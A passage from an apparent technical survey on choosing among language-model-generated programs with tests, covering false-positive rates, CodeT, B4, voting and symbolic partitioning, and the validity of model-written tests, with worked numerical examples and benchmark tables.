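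Stroebl and colleagues also compared how readable the accepted programs were. They told models to follow one of four style rules: use `camelCase` names, use `snake_case` names, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. They drew 50 programs per HumanEval task for each rule. False positives broke the rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and rule.

The experiment doesn't test whether choosing the tidiest passing program would help, though this result might suggest it. Harder tasks produce more false positives and may also produce messier code, in which case tidiness would help to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones but not right programs from wrong ones on the same task.

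### Do stronger models produce more false positives?

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often a passing program is wrong, and report that this is more likely with weaker models. Iyengar measured how often a wrong program passes, and this rate rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents the rise as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two findings concern different quantities and don't contradict each other.

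An invented example shows how both can be true. A weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs for an easy task and 1,000 for a hard one. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do 2% of the weak model's wrong programs and 30% of the strong model's.

| Model and task | Correct | Wrong | Wrong but passing | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, easy task | 600 | 400 | 8 | 8 / 608 = 1.3% |
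| Weak, hard task | 10 | 990 | 20 | 20 / 30 = 67% |
| Strong, easy task | 990 | 10 | 3 | 3 / 993 = 0.3% |
| Strong, hard task | 700 | 300 | 90 | 90 / 790 = 11% |

The strong model's wrong programs are 15 times as likely to pass as the weaker model's. But the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, so its accepted programs are more often correct on both tasks.

The example also reproduces the limit that Stroebl and colleagues found. With unlimited samples, the weak model succeeds in 98.7% of runs on the easy task and 33.3% on the hard one, an average of 66%. The strong model averages 84.5% with a single sample, which the weak model can never match, however many samples it draws.

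The comparison also depends on how researchers average the results. In the pooled results from both tasks, 28 of the weak model's 638 accepted programs are wrong (4.4%), compared with 93 of the strong model's 1,783 (5.2%). The weak model now looks slightly better because nearly all of its accepted programs come from the easy task. Averaging over tasks gives the hard task equal weight, which is appropriate when the system must return one program for each task. This difference in averaging may be why the EvalPlus results from single attempts showed only a small difference between models in the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Stroebl and colleagues found a clear trend.

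Weaker models do not necessarily have a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. If every correct program passes, the ratio of wrong to correct programs among those accepted is f(1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of candidates that are correct and f is the false positive rate, the fraction of wrong candidates that pass. In the EvalPlus results, CodeGen-16B wrote 2.7 wrong programs for each correct one and GPT-4 wrote 0.31, a difference of 8.7 times. GPT-4's false positive rate was 6.2 times as high as CodeGen's, which offset most of that difference. If it had been nine times as high, GPT-4's accepted programs would have been wrong more often than CodeGen's.

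Iyengar's result for HumanEval and MBPP comes from a new analysis of programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, not from an independent experiment. On MBPP, the rank correlation between ability and false positive rate was 0.95 across 10 models, almost as high as on HumanEval.

Errors in the judging suite could produce part of this trend. Suppose that 10% of each of two models' wrong programs pass the tests used for selection, and that the judging suite mistakenly rejects 2% of correct programs. Each model writes 1,000 programs. If the first model is right 10% of the time, 90 of its 900 wrong programs pass. The judging suite also labels 2 correct programs as wrong, and these pass too, so the measured false positive rate is 92/902, or 10.2%. If the second model is right 90% of the time, only 10 of its 100 wrong programs pass, but the judging suite mislabels 18 correct ones, so the measured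 rate is 28/118, or 24%.

This concern applies particularly to MBPP. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP tasks in his data, the number before any exclusions. If his rates include the 21 broken tasks and the 28 on which every accepted program failed, many correct programs are counted as false positives, and stronger models write more correct programs. HumanEval has fewer known faults of this kind.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is partly real. Iyengar also studied 19 reward models on competition mathematics problems. For 16 of them, wrong answers by Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Faulty program tests cannot explain this difference. It disappeared when he adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to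 a stronger model has to measure the false positive rate again.

### Contest problems with public tests

Iyengar's work on CodeContests provides newer evidence, though it uses programs from Brown and colleagues' release. He ran 80,403 of them, written by Gemma-7B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, on each problem's public tests to select programs and then on the full set to judge them. The 140 problems are much harder than those in HumanEval.

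Better models again had higher false positive rates, but the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, so the main obstacle was that the models seldom wrote a correct program. Iyengar's planner, which chose the models and the number of samples (N) for each budget, had a success rate of 2.9% at a budget of 4 small-model samples per problem, 7.1% at 16, 11.0% at 64 and 15.3% at 256. Each fourfold increase added about four points, with no sign of levelling off. Because the planner could switch to a stronger model as the budget grew, the rise cannot be attributed to N alone.

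A few public examples reject wrong programs better than HumanEval's larger number of tests. A contest example often requires a program to carry out the whole calculation, so a weak model's wrong program seldom prints the right answer by accident. A short HumanEval function, by contrast, can be right for ordinary inputs and wrong only for unusual ones. The comparison also involves weak models, whose mistakes are easier to catch. Iyengar did not test a model as strong as GPT-4o on these problems, and the public tests may accept a larger share of such a model's wrong programs.

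A low false positive rate does not guarantee that accepted programs are trustworthy at every sample size. Li and colleagues drew a million samples per problem and found that, before they added tests to CodeContests, 62% of the accepted programs they inspected were wrong. Iyengar used much smaller sample sizes.

The full CodeContests suite also gives some wrong verdicts. Brown and colleagues found that it rejects some correct programs. If such a program passes the public tests, Iyengar's method counts it as a false positive, which makes the public tests look worse than they are. Wrong programs that pass the full suite have the opposite effect.

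### Filters of known strength

In all of these experiments, the existing tests determined the false positive rate. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) set it deliberately in *Test-Time Self-Play*. Their paper proposes training a model on practice problems it invents, and compares this method with ordinary sampling and voting under stronger and weaker filters.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 28 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent problems. The model had solved each chosen problem at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time. Seven filters were used to select programs. The weakest accepted every program, and three others were designed to reject 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs. The last three used the problem's public tests, its private tests, or both.

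To build the three adjustable filters, Yoshiyama and colleagues used the full tests to sort 512 programs per problem into correct and wrong. They recorded which wrong programs each available test rejected, then picked the set of tests whose combined rejections came closest to the target. Some tests came from the benchmark and others from Qwen3-8B. They kept a model-written input only if all the correct programs gave the same output for it.

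The 25% filter had an average of 1.3 tests per problem and the 75% filter had 1.5, compared with 2.9 in the public suites. The stronger filters used different tests but hardly more of them. As with the reduced HumanEval+ suite, choosing so few tests well required many programs already known to be wrong.

Extra samples improved ordinary sampling mainly when the filter was strong. The success formula shows why. Yoshiyama and colleagues list the model's solve rate on each of 28 problems, and the table below applies the formula to those rates. It assumes that each filter rejects exactly its target share on every problem and never rejects a correct program. The figures are calculated averages, not the scores they measured.

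| Wrong programs rejected | 1 sample | 8 samples | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 25% | 27% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| 75% | 27% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 27% | 66% | 100% |

With any of the weak filters, eight samples bring the success rate within a percentage point of its limit, and further sampling is worthwhile only with the perfect filter. Even a filter that rejects three-quarters of the wrong programs leaves the success rate below one half.

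The full set of tests is both the strongest filter and the standard for deciding which programs are correct, so the experiment cannot reveal a false positive at that setting. Brown and colleagues' figures have the same problem. The adjustable filters also reject a similar share of wrong programs on every problem, whereas real suites tend to be good on most problems and poor on a few. With only 28 problems and one small model, the measured scores have wide margins of error.

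Yoshiyama and colleagues also tested a voting method, which runs every candidate on the same inputs, gives it a point for each output that matches another candidate's, and returns the program with the most points. This method needs inputs but no expected outputs. Unlike grouping by identical behaviour, it gives credit for partial agreement.

To see when voting works, they grouped the model's programs by behaviour and ranked the groups by size. When the correct programs formed the largest group, voting did well, slightly better than their own training method. When the correct group came second, accuracy dropped sharply, and when it came third or lower, voting found no correct program. The correct group was the largest on only ten of the 28 problems. The model solved each of those ten at least 43% of the time, and each of the other 18 less than 30% of the time.

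If the correct group contains 25% of the candidates and the largest wrong group contains 30%, voting alone picks the wrong group, and drawing more samples cannot fix this. One test that rejects the wrong group may be enough to put the correct one first. Filtering candidates with tests before voting can therefore select the correct group, provided that the tests catch the model's most common mistake.

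## Reranking candidates with tests the model wrote

People who ask a model for a program rarely supply tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, give the example of GitHub Copilot, whose users cannot realistically write tests for every function they want. Some systems therefore have a language model write the tests too. A generated test can have the wrong expected output, so a system that kept only the candidates passing every test might keep none. Most systems instead rank the candidates by both their test results and how much the candidates agree with one another.

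### AlphaCode's filter and clusters

AlphaCode first filtered its candidate programs with human-written example tests. The programs that passed could still far outnumber its ten submissions, so a separate model generated more test inputs, without expected outputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs, clustered those with identical outputs, and took one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, to avoid using several submissions on programs that behave the same way. On Codeforces, the system performed at roughly the level of the median competitor, and Li and colleagues list filtering and clustering among the steps essential to that result.

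Clustering needs no expected outputs, but it favors any large group of programs that produce the same outputs, whether or not they are correct. On a hard problem, a model may write many programs that return 0 for every input, and these all fall into the same cluster. Example tests should remove most such programs before clustering. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the clustering step without example tests, these trivial programs formed large clusters that the system then selected.

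### How CodeT scores agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed CodeT, which adds expected outputs to the generated inputs. It needs no training and uses the same model to write the programs and the tests.

1. The model samples N programs from the function's header and description.
2. The model samples tests from a prompt with the same header and description, a placeholder for the function body, and the start of an `assert` statement. The model completes the statement with an input and an expected output. The prompt contains no candidate program, so a test can't copy a particular program's mistake.
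3. The system runs every program on every test. On HumanEval, with 100 programs and an average of 391 tests from code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model in the study, that comes to about 39,000 runs per task. Each run has a limit of 0.1 seconds.
4. The system groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group is a consensus set.
5. The system multiplies the number of programs in each set by the number of tests they pass, and returns any program from the set with the highest score.

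In an example from the paper, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, for a score of 6, and a third program passes four tests, for a score of 4. CodeT returns one of the two, whereas counting only the tests passed would have selected the third. If a system may submit several programs, CodeT takes one from each of the highest-scoring sets.

The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs vary so much that two of them seldom pass the same tests by chance. Separate prompts make the samples independent in the narrow sense that no program influences a test. But if a description is easy to misread in a particular way, the model is likely to make the same mistake in both programs and tests, even though it samples them independently.

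### CodeT's results in 2022

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one submitted program. The "single program" column is for greedy decoding, and the other two are for selection from 100 candidates. All of these models are long out of date.

| Model | HumanEval: single program | HumanEval: clusters | HumanEval: CodeT | MBPP: single program | MBPP: clusters | MBPP: CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
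| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 44.5 | 45.9 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| InCoder-6B | 16.4 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| CodeGen-16B | 29.7 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 42.4 | 41.0 | 49.5 |

CodeT beat AlphaCode-style clustering for every model when only one submission counted. With ten submissions, the number AlphaCode allowed, clustering did better for CodeGen-16B (64.4% against 59.3% on HumanEval, and 73.6% against 68.5% on MBPP). Programs counted as correct if they passed the benchmarks' original tests, so some were probably false positives.

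To find out which part of the score mattered, Chen, Zhang and colleagues ranked the consensus sets by each part separately on HumanEval.

| Model | Single program | Number of programs only | Number of tests only | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 |

Choosing the program that passed the most generated tests was worse than not selecting at all for the two weaker models. Test counts alone helped only code-davinci-002, which wrote the best tests. Counting programs helped all three models, and combining the two counts helped most.

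Other changes made less difference. Removing duplicate programs before scoring raised code-cushman-001's score from 44.5% to 46.9% on HumanEval but lowered it from 55.4% to 54.7% on MBPP. On CodeContests, about 92 of every 1,000 programs always returned a constant or their own input, and removing them raised CodeT's score from 2.1% to 2.7%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also used the contest benchmarks to compare generated tests with human-written examples. In one experiment, they added a single example to each problem description. They drew 50 programs per problem from code-davinci-002 for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests, then selected among them using CodeT alone, the example alone, or the example followed by CodeT.

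| Benchmark | Single program | CodeT | Example filter | Example filter, then CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3 | 47.3 | 43.6 | 49.6 |
| APPS, interview | 6.4 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| APPS, competition | 2.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| CodeContests | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

On the easier problems, selecting with CodeT did slightly better than selecting with the example, and using both did best. On CodeContests, using the example alone solved three times as many problems as CodeT, and adding CodeT afterwards slightly lowered the score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor generated tests. A model that rarely solves a problem also has trouble working out the right output for a test, so generated tests are least useful on the hard tasks where selection matters most.

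### When a shared misreading wins

Suppose a model writes eight programs and fifteen tests for a task. Three programs are correct, and the other five share one misreading of the description. Twelve tests have the right expected output, and the other three contain the same misreading. The correct programs pass the twelve right tests. The wrong programs pass nine tests, the three mistaken ones and six of the right ones. CodeT's formula multiplies the number of programs in a set by the number of tests they pass, so the correct set scores 3 × 12 = 36, the wrong set scores 5 × 9 = 45, and CodeT selects a wrong program.

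In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing more tests better evidence than agreement among more programs. With the square root, the correct set scores 20.8 against 20.1. On HumanEval, reducing the weight of the program count improved the results of all three Codex models.

Two of the paper's own cases show what the square root can and cannot fix.

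| Task | Correct set | Largest wrong set shown | Plain product, correct : wrong | With square root, correct : wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the vowels from a text | 31 programs, 170 tests | 41 programs, 147 tests | 5,270 : 6,027 | 947 : 941 |
| Check whether a string's length is prime | 9 programs, 222 tests | 20 programs, 205 tests | 1,998 : 4,100 | 666 : 917 |

In the vowel task, the wrong programs don't handle capital letters, and the correct set ranks first only under the formula with the square root. In the prime-length task, the wrong programs fail on strings of one character. They pass nearly as many tests as the correct programs, and there are twice as many of them, so they rank first under both formulas.

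With code-cushman-001, the pool of 100 programs contained at least one correct program for about 127 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, but for 53 of those tasks the top set contained none. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined these cases by hand and attributed a fifth to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import statements. In the rest, they found that the model had misunderstood the task, which is when wrong programs are most likely to agree.

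Sampling more programs does not correct a choice of this kind. If the tests stay fixed and three-eighths of the programs are correct on average, both sets grow in proportion, and chance variation matters less and less. For the invented task, the chance of returning a correct program is roughly:

| Programs drawn | Plain product | With square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 15% | 60% |
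| 1,000 | 0.02% | 84% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 99.9% |

The two formulas' failure rates move in opposite directions as N grows because the task lies close to the threshold for both. For the failure rate to fall, correct programs must make up more than 3/7 of the pool (43%) with the plain product and more than 36% with the square root. If only 30% were correct, both formulas would fail more often as N grew.

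*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for the plain product. The outcome depends on each set's expected share of the programs multiplied by its number of tests. As N grows with the tests held fixed, the chance that a given wrong set outscores the correct one goes to zero if the wrong set's value is lower than the correct set's, and to one if it is higher.

They also prove that if a system picks the program that passes the most tests, its accuracy goes to zero as the number of wrong programs increases. They count a tie between a correct and a wrong program as a failure. If every generated test is right and the system breaks ties at random, accuracy instead approaches the precision ceiling. If some tests are mistaken, accuracy can fall, as in the earlier example with one faulty test in ten.

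### B4's probabilistic score

CodeT multiplies two counts because a larger product seems to be better evidence. B4, by Chen, Hong and colleagues, instead uses a score derived from a probability model. For each consensus set, it calculates how probable the whole table of passes and failures would be if the set's programs and tests were correct and all the others were wrong. It returns a program from the set with the highest probability.

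The model has four unknown rates: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are correct, and the chances that a wrong program passes a correct test and a mistaken test. B4 averages over the possible values of each rate. With Beta distributions as the starting assumptions, or priors, the score is a product of four Beta functions, which gave the method its name:

B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) · B(x + α, N − x + 1) · B(y + α, M − y + 1).

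Here B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), x is the number of programs in the set, and y is the number of tests they pass. The other programs produce m₁ results on the set's tests, of which n₁ are passes, and m₀ results on the remaining tests, of which n₀ are passes. The constants α and β are adjustable. A large α favours large sets, and a large β corresponds to assuming that wrong programs rarely pass mistaken tests.

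Chen, Hong and colleagues checked that last assumption with programs and tests from five models on HumanEval. An incorrect program had a near-zero chance of passing an incorrect test on most tasks, but its chance of passing a correct test varied widely.

On the invented task with eight programs, β determines whether the correct or the wrong set scores higher. The table contains 15 coincidences if the three correct programs are taken as right, because the five wrong programs each pass three mistaken tests, and 18 if the five wrong programs are taken as right, because the three correct programs each pass six tests that would have to be mistaken. With α = 1,000 and β = 10,000, the wrong set scores 1.6 times as high as the correct one. Raising β to 100,000 makes each coincidence count as about ten times less likely, so the three extra coincidences make the correct set score about 630 times as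 high as the wrong one. Both values of β are among the three default settings that Cai (2026) examines in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*.

Across five models and three benchmarks, Chen, Hong and colleagues report that B4 achieved average relative improvements of up to 12% over the strongest earlier rule, and up to 50% in the hardest cases, where few programs were correct. Relative gains can look large when the starting rate is low, since a rise from 2% to 3% is a 50% gain. B4 also beat CodeT and test counting in simulations at every number of programs and tests tried, even when it used fixed constants instead of up-to-date estimates of the four rates. However, the simulated data came from B4's own model, which favours B4.

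 B4 did not receive the true rates, but its assumptions about how passes and failures arise held exactly.

B4 relies on two assumptions that may not hold for real programs: all correct programs pass the same tests, and each wrong program passes or fails each test independently of the others. Wrong programs that misread the task in the same way violate the second assumption. Cai looked for violations of the first in 1,345 stored tables of test results, each covering 16 programs. In 571 tables, at least one program passed every held-out test, and in 156 of those, two such programs had different results on the generated tests. Each table had at most eight held-out tests, so some of the programs that passed them all may still have been wrong.

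B4 also simplifies by treating the programs in a set as either all correct or all wrong. Cai calculated the exact probability that each program is correct under the same model. At the default settings, using these probabilities never changed the choice in 4,035 comparisons on the stored tables or 2,421 on older data. More exact arithmetic therefore seems to offer little, and better selection would have to come from different priors or better tests.

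### Rules that need only inputs

Later methods mostly drop the expected outputs, the part of a generated test a model is most likely to get wrong. They differ in where they get inputs and how they use disagreements.

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, study functional majority voting, the rule described earlier that gives a program one point for every output it shares with another program. The system first discards any candidate that crashes, times out or gives an invalid result. An invented example with four inputs shows how the vote differs from grouping by identical behaviour:

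| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| B, one mistake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C, one mistake | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| D, wrong | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| E, wrong | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

D and E form the largest group of identical programs, so strict grouping returns a wrong program. Voting returns A because B and C give the same output as A wherever they are correct.

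On LiveCodeBench, a random program from Qwen3-4B-Instruct was correct 30.8% of the time. Voting over 64 programs raised this to 41.2%, and at least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs so the quality of generated inputs would not affect the results. A system that has to generate its own inputs may do worse.

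S\* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) generates inputs for particular pairs of programs. It first runs the candidates on the public tests and has the model fix the failures. This fits the candidates to those tests, so passing them is weak evidence of correctness. To choose among the candidates, S\* groups them by their outputs on generated inputs and compares the groups in pairs. For each pair, a language model writes inputs meant to make the two programs behave differently, the system runs both programs, and the model uses the results to choose between them.

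These comparisons don't depend on group size, so a small correct group can beat a large wrong one. But the method relies on the model's judgement of which output is right, and it takes many model calls. CodeT sorted 100 programs from code-cushman-001 into about 27 sets on average, and comparing every pair of 27 groups would take 351 comparisons.

Ouyang and Chen (2026) present DiffCodeGen in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*. It selects among candidates without calling a model. It creates inputs by coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps altering inputs and uses the code they reach to guide further changes, then clusters the candidates by how similarly they behave.

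In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) group candidate programs by behavior and return one from the largest group. They first remove the candidates that fail the problem's public examples. They then use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible values and records the conditions under which it takes each path. A solver looks for a valid input that makes two programs give different results. The system puts the programs in different groups if the solver finds such an input, and treats them as equivalent if it finds none within the time limit.

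In one LiveCodeBench problem, the input is a list of 1 to 13 integers between −9 and 9. All ten candidate programs passed the public tests, but the solver found an input, the list 0, 0, −1, for which one program returns 0 and another returns 1. Further searches divided the ten programs into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

The time limit makes "equivalent" an approximation. Each search is limited to 15 seconds, and each path to about 4 seconds, so two programs that differ only on a hard-to-reach input can end up in the same group. To save time, the system compares each new program with only one member of each existing group.

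### Comparisons with CodeT on the same models

Cho and colleagues compared these approaches on seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, drawing ten programs per task. The table shows their results averaged over the models. SRank is another method that uses generated tests to group programs, and the language-model judge is the model that wrote the programs, choosing among them.

| Selector | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
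|---|---|---|
| Random program | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| Language-model judge | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SRank | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Symbolic partitioning | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| At least one of ten correct | 87.3% | 70.4% |

CodeT achieved about a third of the possible gain on both benchmarks, and symbolic partitioning about 60%. The judge barely improved on a random choice, which suggests that most of the useful information comes from running the programs. Symbolic partitioning's advantage over CodeT was largest for weak models. For Llama 3.1 8B on LiveCodeBench, CodeT reached 18.0% and symbolic partitioning 25.6%, out of a possible 27.4%. For gpt-oss-20b, the two were almost equal, at 87.8% and 88.1%.

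Symbolic partitioning first filters candidates on the public examples, which CodeT's scoring rule does not use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the symbolic search. Part of the advantage probably comes from the filter, since the 2022 experiments showed how much a single example can help on contest problems. CodeT needs extra model calls to write its tests, while symbolic partitioning needs none but uses processor time to run the solver.

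Launer and colleagues compared functional majority voting with two other selectors on LiveCodeBench, using 64 programs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A randomly chosen program was correct 37.7% of the time. Voting by the similarity of the programs' text reached 48.1%. GenCluster, which clusters programs by behaviour and ranks the clusters in a tournament judged by a language model, reached 52.7%. Functional majority voting matched or outperformed GenCluster without needing a judge.

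### What more samples do to a vote

Every rule that favours the largest group has the limit described earlier for majority votes. More samples make the system more likely to select the model's most common behaviour, whether or not it is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* measures this on 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each from Llama 3.2 1B. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose to 88%, while the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 answers.

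A correct answer can win such a vote without a majority. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the cases where voting worked, the correct answer won because the wrong answers were scattered. CodeT's second assumption is that incorrect programs are scattered in the same way, but this does not always hold. Launer and colleagues report that their models agreed substantially on incorrect programs.

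Better inputs can change which group of programs is largest, an option that isn't available when voting on mathematical answers. If weak inputs have put programs with different mistakes into one large group, a new input may split it and leave the correct programs as the largest group. But new inputs can't separate programs that make the same mistake on every input, and they can split the correct programs when a task allows several right answers.

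Cai shows that for some tasks no rule of this kind can work, however cleverly it uses the results. Imagine that a model writes two tests, and that 97% of its programs pass both, 1% pass only the first, 1% pass only the second and 1% pass neither. Two quite different situations produce these figures:

- Both tests are right, 96% of the programs are correct, and each wrong program has an even chance of passing each test.
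- Both tests are mistaken, about 1% of the programs are correct and fail both, and nearly all the wrong programs share the tests' mistake.

The pass/fail results alone cannot distinguish the two situations. A program that passes both tests is correct about 99% of the time in one and never in the other, and drawing more programs only confirms the percentages. The second situation is extreme, and B4's default priors assign it a very low probability, but a milder form occurs when a misleading description leads a model to make the same mistake in its programs and its tests. One test whose expected output is known to be correct would distinguish the two situations if its input exposes the shared mistake.

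## How errors in model-written tests affect selection

Some generated tests have a wrong expected output, so correct programs fail them. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a HumanEval task that asks for the sum of the character codes of a string's capital letters. For "woArBld" the answer is 65 + 66 = 131, but a model's test expected 213 because the model also counted a capital R that isn't in the string. Other tests have the right expected output but an input too easy to expose a bug, like the lists of integers in the positive-numbers task. The most harmful fault occurs when the model misreads the task in the same way in both the program and the test, so that the test accepts the wrong program and rejects correct ones.

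Usami and colleagues built faulty programs to show that tests can miss a fault because their inputs are too easy or because their expected outputs repeat the program's mistake. They wrote 96 small tasks, such as rotating a list, and one faulty program for each. The tasks had so few possible inputs that they could check every program on all of them. When the expected outputs in the tests came from the faulty program, all 96 faulty programs passed. When the expected outputs were correct and at least one input exposed the fault, none passed. For 72 of the tasks, they also found three inputs on which the faulty program gave the right output, and all 72 faulty programs passed tests that used those inputs, even though the expected outputs were correct.

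### Which faults more tests can cure

Adding tests can do harm if a program has to pass all of them. If each test has an independent 90% chance of being valid, meaning that a correct program passes it, a correct program passes every test in a suite of 10 about 35% of the time and in a suite of 50 about 0.5% of the time.

Counting the tests that each program passes avoids this problem. In a comparison between a correct program and a wrong one, only the tests that exactly one of them passes affect the result. Both programs pass a valid test with an easy input, and both usually fail a test whose expected output is wrong in an arbitrary way. The correct program gains a point from every valid test that exposes the bug, and the wrong program gains one from every test whose expected output contains the same mistake. The table gives the chance that the correct program wins in two invented cases,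 with ties broken at random.

| Number of tests | 10% expose the bug, 5% repeat the mistake | 5% expose the bug, 10% repeat the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.1% |

More tests from the same source therefore make up for easy inputs and scattered wrong expected outputs, as long as more tests expose the bug than repeat it. Otherwise, adding tests makes it more certain that the wrong program is chosen.

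### How often generated tests are valid

Recent measurements of how many model-written tests are valid vary widely with the task. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) report that 35% to 51% of a Gemma model's tests were valid on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many different software libraries. On LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems designed to be harder than HumanEval's, 54% to 73% of a Qwen coding model's tests were valid.

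Results for Java are no better. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 write tests for all 393 classes in six open-source projects. Nearly 20% of the tests did not compile, and almost 43% did not pass. The study judged the tests against the projects' existing code, so some of the failing tests may have exposed real bugs.

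A test suite is much less likely to be free of errors than a single test. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models from 2023 and 2024 write tests from the task descriptions alone. On HumanEval, 78% of the tests were valid, but the whole suite was valid for only 52% of tasks. On APPS, the figures were 67% and 36%. They left out tasks that every model had solved, so the remaining tasks were harder than average.

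*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in programs for industrial controllers, which read inputs and update outputs in repeated cycles. In a pilot with eight models and 24 tasks, 54 of the 192 planned test suites were missing, malformed or unable to finish. In the other 138, 84% of the cycles had the right expected outputs, but the reference program fully passed only 75 suites (54%).

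Invalid model-written tests usually have the wrong expected output. Huang and colleagues classified GPT-4's invalid HumanEval tests and found that 99.3% of the invalid tests it wrote from descriptions had a valid input but a wrong expected output. This supports selection rules that use only the generated inputs and compare the candidates' outputs with each other.

### How often they expose bugs

In the controller pilot, Chen, Hu and colleagues made 50 small changes to reference programs, such as replacing one comparison with another. Suites that accepted the original program rejected the changed one in 99 of 135 cases (73%, 95% confidence interval 51% to 91%). Only 43 of the 192 planned suites accepted the original and rejected at least one changed version.

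Models do worst on bugs that are hard to expose. In one TestCase-Eval task, a model must write a test that makes a given wrong program fail. Yang and colleagues sorted these programs by how many official tests each had passed before failing, with more passes meaning a harder bug. Qwen3-32B exposed 53% of the easy bugs and 33% of the hard ones, while human experts exposed 95% and 92%. A system that has already filtered its candidates with tests is left mainly with hard bugs, so Qwen3-32B's average of 44% probably overstates how many of the remaining bugs its tests would expose.

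TestCase-Eval scores only the test inputs that a model writes. The expected outputs come from human solutions already known to be correct. A model that also had to predict the outputs would make further mistakes.

### Tests written with faulty code in view

Many tools show the model a program and ask it to write tests. If the program is wrong, the model may assume that its behaviour is intended. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, each with one correct program and one wrong program that a model had written. The table averages their results over the three benchmarks.

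| Shown to the model | Valid tests | Wrong programs exposed by a valid test |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct program | 74% | 78% |
| Description and wrong program | 47% | 63% |
| Correct program only | 62% | 64% |
| Wrong program only | 47% | 42% |

Adding a wrong program to the description lowered the share of valid tests by 25 percentage points. When it is unclear whether a candidate program is correct, a model writes better tests from the description alone.

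The wrong programs also passed more of the tests that the model wrote after seeing them. When the model had no description, they passed 34.8% of these tests, compared with 26.3% of the tests written from correct programs. Easier inputs alone cannot explain the difference, because correct programs would also have passed more often, but the share of valid tests fell from 62% to 47%. At least some of the tests must have copied the program's mistake.

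Huang and colleagues found that models writing tests were misled less by their own wrong code than by wrong code from elsewhere. Replacing a correct program with a wrong one lowered the share of valid tests by 8.5 percentage points when the model had written the programs itself and by 17.1 points when they came from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between a model's ability to write code and its resistance to being misled.

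### More tests for the same candidates

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tests while keeping the number of candidate programs fixed. For each HumanEval+ task, one model wrote 200 programs and another wrote 100 tests, each of which could contain several inputs and outputs. The system returned the program that passed the most tests, and the researchers checked it against the benchmark's own test suite. To estimate results for smaller numbers of programs and tests, they repeatedly drew random subsets of both.

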